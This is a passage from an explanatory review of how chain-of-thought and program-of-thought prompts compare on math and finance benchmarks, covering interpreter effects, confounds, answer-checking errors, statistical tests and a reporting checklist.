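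The model's direct predictions were almost perfect for pairs that had appeared together in training. This fits Claude Opus 4.5's high scores without written reasoning on MATH and old AIME problems, many of which it had probably memorized. The experiment involved no arithmetic, so the link to mathematics is otherwise an analogy. Prystawski and colleagues say their findings apply mainly to zero-shot prompts, since a few-shot prompt supplies examples of the steps.

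### How common each format is in training text

If familiarity matters, the formats most common in training text should work best. To test this, Nitarach and colleagues counted phrases in 81.7 trillion tokens of text of the kind used to train models. In DataComp-LM, a filtered collection of web pages, phrases linked to equations appeared 69.6 million times. That was 3.79 times as often as phrases linked to step-by-step text (18.4 million) and 121 times as often as phrases linked to code (0.6 million). In seven unfiltered collections, equation phrases were 19 to 61 times as common as code phrases.

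These ratios depend heavily on the phrases chosen. For code, the researchers counted strings that a PoT prompt or reply would contain, such as "write Python code to solve" and "return answer". They left common lines such as "import numpy" out of the total, so ordinary Python without the chosen phrases did not count. For equations, they included general typesetting commands, so a fraction in a worked step-by-step solution would count as equation language. The fraction command alone accounted for 23.9 million of the matches.

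Nitarach and colleagues present the scan as a correlation, and their accuracy results only partly fit it. GPT-5 solved a net 199 more of the 1,438 OlympiadBench problems when it wrote equations before the code than with the plain PoT prompt. But code, by far the rarest format in the count, beat CoT by 9 points on FinanceMath. How often a model has seen Python can affect how well it writes the program, but not how accurately the interpreter runs it.

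Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Program-of-Thought Works for Reasoning?*, asked which programs models learn from best. They scored each program's complexity by the size, variety and nesting of its parts, its operators and quantities, and its number of branches and loops. They then trained versions of LLaMA, a family of open models from Meta, on 1,700 programs of low, medium or high complexity.

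Programs of medium complexity gave the best results on four sets of word problems. The differences were small in the largest model, which had 65 billion parameters, so the effect may matter little for today's much stronger models. The model trained on medium complexity mostly wrote programs of that complexity (61.1%), but these were correct less often (46.1%) than its less common simple programs (53.4%). The simple programs were probably written for easier problems, which would explain some of that difference.

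Bi and colleagues also found that training on code worked better than training on text in the smallest model. An interpreter ran the programs, but the model had no such help with text, so the comparison does not show that code is easier to learn.

### Code as a way of organizing a problem

Code may also help even if it is never run. A program has to name every quantity, define it before using it and put the steps in order, while prose can leave these things vague. On this view, even unexecuted code should lead to more accurate answers than ordinary written steps. The survey *Code to Think, Think to Code* (2025) describes several methods built on this idea. One rewrites a question as code-like text to help a model keep track of conditions, and another trains models on records of how a program's variables change as it runs.

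Chen and colleagues' test with meaningless variable names gives this idea some support, because it suggests that clear names help a model write the right program. It does not show that a program helps a model that must do the calculation itself.

Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, tested that directly. They gave six models 1,113 problems from 40 kinds of task, including arithmetic, sorting, geometry and finding the best route through a network. In one condition, the prompt asked for reasoning in ordinary language and forbade code. In another, the model wrote a Python program, worked through it in text and stated the answer. They then ran the same programs in Python.

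| Condition | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Reasoning in ordinary language | 17.21 |
| Program that the model works through itself | 17.37 |
| The same program run by Python | 48.84 |

Writing code without running it made practically no difference to accuracy (95% confidence interval −0.30 to +0.61 points), while running it added 31.47 points. The second comparison isolates the effect of running the code unusually well, because the programs were identical and only the way of carrying them out changed.

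The gain from running the code is the share of problems that only Python got right minus the share that only the model got right when it worked through the same program. These shares were 33.08% and 1.61%, and the second includes cases where the program crashed. The programs were correct in 48.84% of cases, so the model misstated the result of a correct program about two times in three. When the program was wrong, the model still reached the right answer only about 3% of the time.

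These results favor the explanations based on carrying out the calculation over the one based on how code organizes a problem. However, a modest benefit from organizing the problem as code could have gone undetected, because the models were so bad at working through correct programs that a better plan would seldom have led to a better answer.

Tong and colleagues also argue mathematically that code is never worse than ordinary language for writing down a solution. The argument assumes that both contain the same useful information and that ordinary language only adds irrelevant variation, which is close to assuming the conclusion. As a practical check, they had models translate programs into ordinary language, and the translations helped about as much as reasoning written in ordinary language from the start.

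The six models included Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but none of the strongest reasoning models. A smaller test on frontier models gave generally similar results. All the tasks had exact answers that a program could compute, so they suited Python far better than olympiad proofs or credit card contracts do. Writing the rules as code might help most on contract questions, which involve minimum fees and exceptions, even if nobody runs the code. A test of this would need to run the same three conditions on a set such as CreditCardQA, with models that make few arithmetic errors.

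## What a fair comparison of prompts requires

Tong and colleagues could attribute about 31 points to the interpreter because they ran the same programs that the models had worked through in text. Few comparisons of prompt formats isolate a single change this way. Usually the tester changes the instruction along with the tools, the token limit, the examples or the marking, and reports a single gap in accuracy.

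### Three questions behind one gap

Suppose a model scores 50% with a CoT prompt and 60% with a PoT prompt. A reader could take that 10-point gap as the answer to any of three questions, and each needs a different test:

- What does the wording do? The tester changes only the instruction and keeps the tools, token limit, examples and marking the same.
- What does an extra procedure do, such as an interpreter or a larger token limit? The tester keeps the instruction the same and adds or removes the procedure.
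- How well does each format do at its best? Each format gets whatever suits it, but the tester spends equal effort on tuning each one and reports what each costs to run.

The usual comparison of chain-of-thought (CoT) with program-of-thought (PoT) prompts does not cleanly answer any of these questions, because it changes the instruction and adds an interpreter at the same time. It also often compares a carefully tuned prompt with one copied from an older paper. A company choosing a format for its own calculations needs to compare the best version of each, while someone studying how models reason needs to separate the effect of a prompt's wording from the effect of the procedure it asks for.

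### What changes along with the prompt

Eight things commonly change when a tester switches formats.

| What changes | How it can distort the gap | How to hold it constant |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreter access | Code gets exact arithmetic and text does not | Test text and code both with and without it |
| Reasoning tokens | One prompt shortens the reasoning, or a tight limit cuts off the longer format | Use one reasoning setting and a limit that almost no reply reaches |
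| Answer-format instructions | One prompt is more exact about units, decimals or the last line | Put the same sentence about the final answer in every prompt |
| Examples | Only one prompt contains a solved problem | Use the same solved problems in the same order, or none |
| Tuning effort | Researchers polish their own prompt and copy the others | Try equally many versions of each, on problems kept out of the final test |
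| Number of samples | Voting over many replies helps text more than code on school problems | Use the same number of replies for each format |
| Retries after code errors | A crashed program gets another attempt and a wrong text answer does not | Allow no retries, or equally many extra attempts for every format |
| Tolerance | A loose margin forgives early rounding, as Chen and colleagues' margin on FinQA did for CoT | Use one stated tolerance for every format |

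Retries are the hardest of these to settle. When Python code crashes, the failure is visible without the reference answer, so a real product could reasonably run the model again, while a wrong text answer looks like any other text answer. Retries therefore belong in a test of each format's best version, with the extra model runs counted, but not in a test of wording.

### Keeping the interpreter in the comparison

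Some researchers would object to testing PoT without an interpreter, even for the sake of fairness, because almost nobody would use the method that way. Chen and colleagues proposed PoT so that a computer would do the calculation.

The objection holds for the best-version test, where PoT should keep its interpreter, but it doesn't help explain why PoT scored higher. A crossed design can serve both purposes because it includes ordinary PoT and the combinations that the usual comparison leaves out.

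| | No interpreter | Interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Ordinary CoT | The model reasons in text and sends its calculations to the interpreter |
| Code | The model writes a program and states the output itself | Ordinary PoT |

Comparing the two columns shows the effect of the interpreter, separately for text and for code. Comparing the two rows shows the effect of writing code instead of text. If the interpreter adds 10 points to accuracy with code and 2 with text, the effect of writing code depends on whether the model has an interpreter, so no single figure can describe it.

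Two earlier sets of results each cover three of the four combinations of text or code, with or without an interpreter, but they omit different ones. Tong and colleagues did not test text with an interpreter, and running the program accounted for nearly all of PoT's lead over text in their tests. The Codex results on GSM8K lack code without an interpreter. Applying a calculator to the text recovered only about a quarter of PoT's lead there, leaving the rest to be explained by the code, its tuned examples and the errors the calculator missed. The results differ partly because GSM8K needs little arithmetic, but also because the studies divided the lead differently. Running all four combinations on the same problems would remove this ambiguity.

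The tester also has to decide whether the model receives the interpreter's output before it gives its final answer, and make the same choice for text and code. With reasoning models, the number of tokens used in each cell matters too, because a model can do the whole calculation in hidden reasoning before it writes any code.

### How much the wording alone matters

If accuracy differs by 4 points between two CoT instructions that mean the same thing, a 4-point gap between CoT and PoT is weak evidence that one format is better. A fair comparison should therefore first measure the spread between equivalent instructions. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the most direct recent test, a small one in which five rewordings of the system prompt changed the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH-500 only modestly. Sprague and colleagues had found much the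 same with four CoT instructions on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

Larger studies reword the problem instead of the instruction. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, had GPT-4.1-mini paraphrase benchmark questions and then used two automatic checks to discard paraphrases that changed the meaning. They tested 13 models, which always took the most likely next token, so random sampling could not explain the differences in their answers. The table shows results for three of the models on 989 GSM8K problems.

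| Model | Original wording (%) | Average over all wordings (%) | Problems with conflicting results across wordings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 94.0 | 89.7 | 15.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.2 | 88.9 | 16.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.9 | 80.0 | 28.5 |

All 13 models scored 3.3 to 6.4 points lower on average across the wordings of GSM8K than on the original. Faulty paraphrases may account for some of that loss. People who checked about 1,250 pairs of questions agreed that the two were equivalent in 92% to 98% of cases, so a few percent of the paraphrases may have changed the problem. The original wording may also have been in the models' training data. A majority vote over the wordings brought most models back to within about 2 points of their original scores, as expected if only one or two wordings of a problem caused the errors.

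GPT-4.1's majority answer was right almost as often as its original answer, but its answer to about one problem in seven switched between right and wrong depending on the wording. These switches matter more for comparing prompts, because a new prompt format will correct some answers and make others wrong even if it is no better.

Paraphrasing questions seems to affect models' scores more than their rankings. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) used GPT-4o mini to write five versions of nearly all of 53,966 benchmark questions. Accuracy dropped significantly, but the order of the models stayed largely the same.

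The order of the solved examples in a few-shot prompt can change accuracy a lot. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, put the same five examples in five different orders before 1,000 MMLU questions, and Qwen3-8B's accuracy ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%. The test covered only one model on multiple-choice questions, and the range is so wide that some orders may have disrupted how the model wrote its answer.

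### Replies cut off before the answer

Verma also changed only the token limit while Qwen3-8B answered the 1,319 GSM8K test problems.

| Token limit | Accuracy (%) | Replies cut off (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08 | 100.0 |
| 256 | 51.55 | 59.2 |
| 512 | 92.04 | 3.0 |
| 1,024 | 93.18 | 0.2 |

With built-in reasoning switched on and a limit of 256 tokens, the model scored 8.4% because the reasoning used up all the tokens. A tester who looked only at that limit would have concluded that reasoning lowered accuracy by about 43 points.

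Giving both formats the same token limit is fair only if replies rarely reach it in either format. A high limit adds few tokens on average because most replies end before reaching it. When Verma raised the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, the average reply grew from 290 to 293 tokens.

The program that runs the model can also affect its score. Verma cites a 2026 survey in which one reasoning model's GSM8K score varied by 16.6 points across five such programs, with the same model and prompts. A tester should use the same program and version for every prompt format.

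### What a required output format costs

A PoT prompt usually requires the model to fit its solution into a program with a certain function name and layout. No recent study of the three formats appears to have isolated the loss of accuracy from that requirement, but two 2026 studies measured the loss from similar ones.

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, compared ten models' free-text answers with their answers in JSON (a layout that programs can read), XML, Markdown and LaTeX. Asking for JSON lowered the MATH-500 scores of the six downloadable models by 1.0 to 11.9 points. The scores of newer commercial models hardly changed, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 1.1 points.

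The loss largely disappeared when the downloadable models reasoned before writing the formatted reply. The average change on MATH-500 across the four layouts was then between −3 and +1 points. Having a model solve the problem in free text and then reformat the solution in a second call worked about as well. Required layouts may therefore distort comparisons of reasoning models less than comparisons of ordinary chat models.

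Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, added a control that comparisons of CoT and PoT could copy. A long JSON prompt differs from "think step by step" in layout, but it also tells the model to list the known values, describe its approach and check each step. Fan therefore wrote a third prompt that asked for the same content in ordinary prose. The table shows accuracy on 100 of the hardest MATH problems, averaged over three runs.

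| Model | Short CoT prompt (%) | Detailed prose prompt (%) | JSON prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

Haiku lost 8 points to the longer instructions and another 28 to the JSON layout. Fan attributes most of Haiku's loss to replies that hit the token limit, which would make it mainly a problem of reply length. GPT-4o-mini's loss has a different cause, because the model still lost 28 points with four times the token limit and no replies cut off.

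The two studies report very different results for Haiku 4.5 with JSON. Lee and colleagues found no loss, possibly because they allowed 8,192 tokens, used a simpler layout or tested all difficulty levels of MATH. Fan also cites an analysis by Yuan and colleagues that found no effect of output format in 43 of 48 scenarios. But even a strong model can lose a little accuracy on hard problems. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on 133 AIME problems fell from 96.2% to 91.0% with JSON, a loss of seven problems.

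### Errors in reading and checking answers

Verma saved one set of Qwen3-8B's replies to GSM8K and scored it with three rules for extracting the final answer. Taking the last number in the reply gave an accuracy of 90.37%, and taking the number after a required marker gave 87.87%. A looser rule, which looked for phrases such as "answer is" or a closing equation, gave 54.59% because it often picked up intermediate results. The first two rules are both reasonable, yet their results differ by 2.5 points, as much as some of the gaps between formats in earlier tests.

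Rules that check whether two mathematical answers are equal err mostly by rejecting correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested a widely used checker on one reasoning model's replies. The checker accepted almost no wrong answers, but it rejected 8% of the correct ones on MATH and 22% on another problem set. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such errors, describes a rule that rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500. In *TinyV* (2025), the most common cause of such errors was a difference in language, as when either the reference or the model's answer contained ordinary words.

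Errors in checking answers matter most when they affect one format more than the other. Suppose a model solves 80% of the problems with either format, and the checker rejects 8% of the correct text answers but none of the correct answers that programs print. Text then scores 73.6% and code 80%, a gap of 6.4 points caused entirely by the checker.

Lee and colleagues found a bias of this kind in their own marking. They marked the same replies with their original rule and with a language model as a judge. The judge accepted an answer that the rule had rejected in 3.3% of free-text replies and 10.5% of Markdown replies. For example, one Markdown reply gave "x = 3, x = 5, x = 7" where the reference answer was "3,5,7". Marking with the judge cut the average measured loss on MATH-500 from 10.1 points to 6.6, so about a third of the apparent loss from formatting had come from marking.

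The choice of marking program can also change a comparison between model versions. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026), the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-14B scored 10.8 points below the base version on MATH-500 with one marking program and 0.8 points below with another.

One remedy is to get the final answer in the same way for every format. In *Hesitation Has a Geometry* (2026), the marking program looked for a boxed answer, then for an explicit statement of the answer, and otherwise had the model restate its answer in a box. Llama 3.1 8B boxed its answer in only 31% of its MATH-500 solutions and none of its GSM8K solutions, so a rule that read only boxes would have marked most of its correct solutions wrong. The tester can also ask for units and decimals when the model restates its answer, which would have resolved the mismatch between percentages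 and fractions on FinanceMath.

A loose check can also accept wrong answers. "Checking the Checkers" describes one that accepted any answer off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more, probably because it allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000. That margin is sensible for financial answers, which need a tolerance, but contest problems with whole-number answers need an exact match, because 12,345 and 12,346 are different answers to a counting problem.

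No extraction rule can fix wrong reference answers, such as those that Tang and colleagues corrected in the finance sets. These errors can affect the accuracy gap between formats if one format is more likely to reproduce them.

### How large a gap has to be

Nitarach and colleagues' 200 FinanceMath problems show how much chance affects a score. If a prompt gets half of them right, the standard error is

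√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 3.5 points,

and the 95% interval is 1.96 times that on either side, or about ±7 points. A measured 50% is therefore compatible with a true accuracy of anywhere from 43% to 57% on problems of this kind.

Two prompts tested on the same problems allow a sharper comparison than their separate intervals suggest. Problems that both prompts solve, or both miss, say nothing about which prompt is better. McNemar's test uses only the problems where they disagree. If *b* problems are solved only with the new prompt and *c* only with the old one, then

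*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*).

If the prompts were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and *z* would lie between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time.

Nitarach and colleagues published these counts for GPT-5 on 1,916 problems. They compared CoT with a prompt that asked for equations first and then CoT. The equation prompt gained 168 problems and lost 144, so

*z* = (168 − 144) / √(168 + 144) = 24 / 17.66 ≈ 1.36,

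which gives *p* ≈ 0.17. If the two prompts were equally good, a difference at least this large would turn up about 17 times in 100. The estimated gain is 1.3 points, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to +3.1. These counts don't establish that writing equations first helped GPT-5.

The counts also appear to be mislabeled. They show a net gain of 9 problems with answers and 20 proofs on OlympiadBench, and a net loss of 13 problems on IMO-AnswerBench. These figures exactly match the differences between CoT and the ordinary F-1 prompt, which doesn't fix the solving method. If the counts come from F-1, they don't isolate the effect of the equations.

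In the researchers' larger sample, which pools 9,163 paired outcomes from all five models on OlympiadBench and IMO-AnswerBench, their prompt did beat CoT significantly, by 1.58 points (*p* < 0.001). However, the sample contains about 1,840 different problems, each repeated for up to five models. A problem that suits equations probably suits them for several models, so the outcomes are not independent and the *p*-value is too small.

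By a rough calculation, *z* would be about 3.7 if the pooled pairs were independent and the prompts disagreed on 16% of them, as they did for GPT-5. If the five models always gained and lost the same problems, *z* would drop to about 1.7 and *p* would rise to about 0.09. The true *z* lies somewhere between, so the pooled result is decent evidence of a small average gain. That average combines a gain of 2.3 points on OlympiadBench with a loss of 1.1 points on IMO-AnswerBench that is small enough to be chance.

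Whether a gap between two prompts is significant can depend on how many problems only one of them gets right, as well as on their scores. Suppose two prompts score 50% and 55% on the same 200 problems. If they disagree on 20 problems, split 15 to 5, *z* is 2.24 and the gap is significant. If they disagree on 60, split 35 to 25, *z* is 1.29 and it isn't. Readers can't distinguish these cases from the published accuracies alone, which is a good reason to publish the result for every problem.

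If exactly one of two prompts gives the right answer on 16% of problems, the true gain must be about 8 percentage points for a 200-problem test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a 2-point gain with the same reliability takes about 3,200 problems, more than most competition or finance benchmarks contain. Running each prompt several times reduces the noise from random word choice, but doesn't increase the number of problems tested.

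### Many comparisons at once

A result with *p* < 0.05 turns up by chance about once in 20 tests of prompts that are equally good. A study that compares four prompts on five models and four benchmarks can easily run dozens of tests. With 20 independent tests and no real differences, the chance of at least one "significant" result is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Nitarach and colleagues ran 60 tests of F-1 against the three other prompts, one for each baseline, model and benchmark. At a threshold of 0.05, chance alone would make about three significant, and 26 were, including one that went against F-1. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 / 60 ≈ 0.0008. Four of the 26 results clearly miss that threshold. Nitarach and colleagues reported the other 22 p-values only as below 0.001, so most of them probably pass. Lee and colleagues found 76 significant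 results in 144 tests, where chance would give about seven.

Choosing the best of many prompts inflates its score, and counting significant results doesn't correct for this. Suppose a tester tries ten equally good prompts on 200 problems, and for any two of them, only one gives the right answer on 16% of the problems. The highest score will be about 3 percentage points above the average by luck alone. If the tester reports that score next to a single, equally good untuned baseline, the new prompt will seem about 3 points better. Choosing the prompt on one set of problems and reporting its score on another removes this advantage.

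### A reporting checklist

A published comparison of prompt formats should give:

- whether it tests wording, an added procedure or each format at its best;
- every prompt in full, with its examples in order, and the number of versions tried for each format;
- the exact model, its reasoning setting, and the program that ran it;
- the interpreter's libraries and time limit, the share of programs that failed, and any retries;
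- the token limit, the tokens each format used, and the share of replies cut off;
- the extraction rule, units, rounding and tolerance, with the share of correct answers wrongly rejected for each format in a sample marked by hand;
- the number of replies per problem and how they were combined;
- the problems gained and lost between each pair of formats, with an interval for the gap;
- the number of comparisons made, including those left out of the paper.
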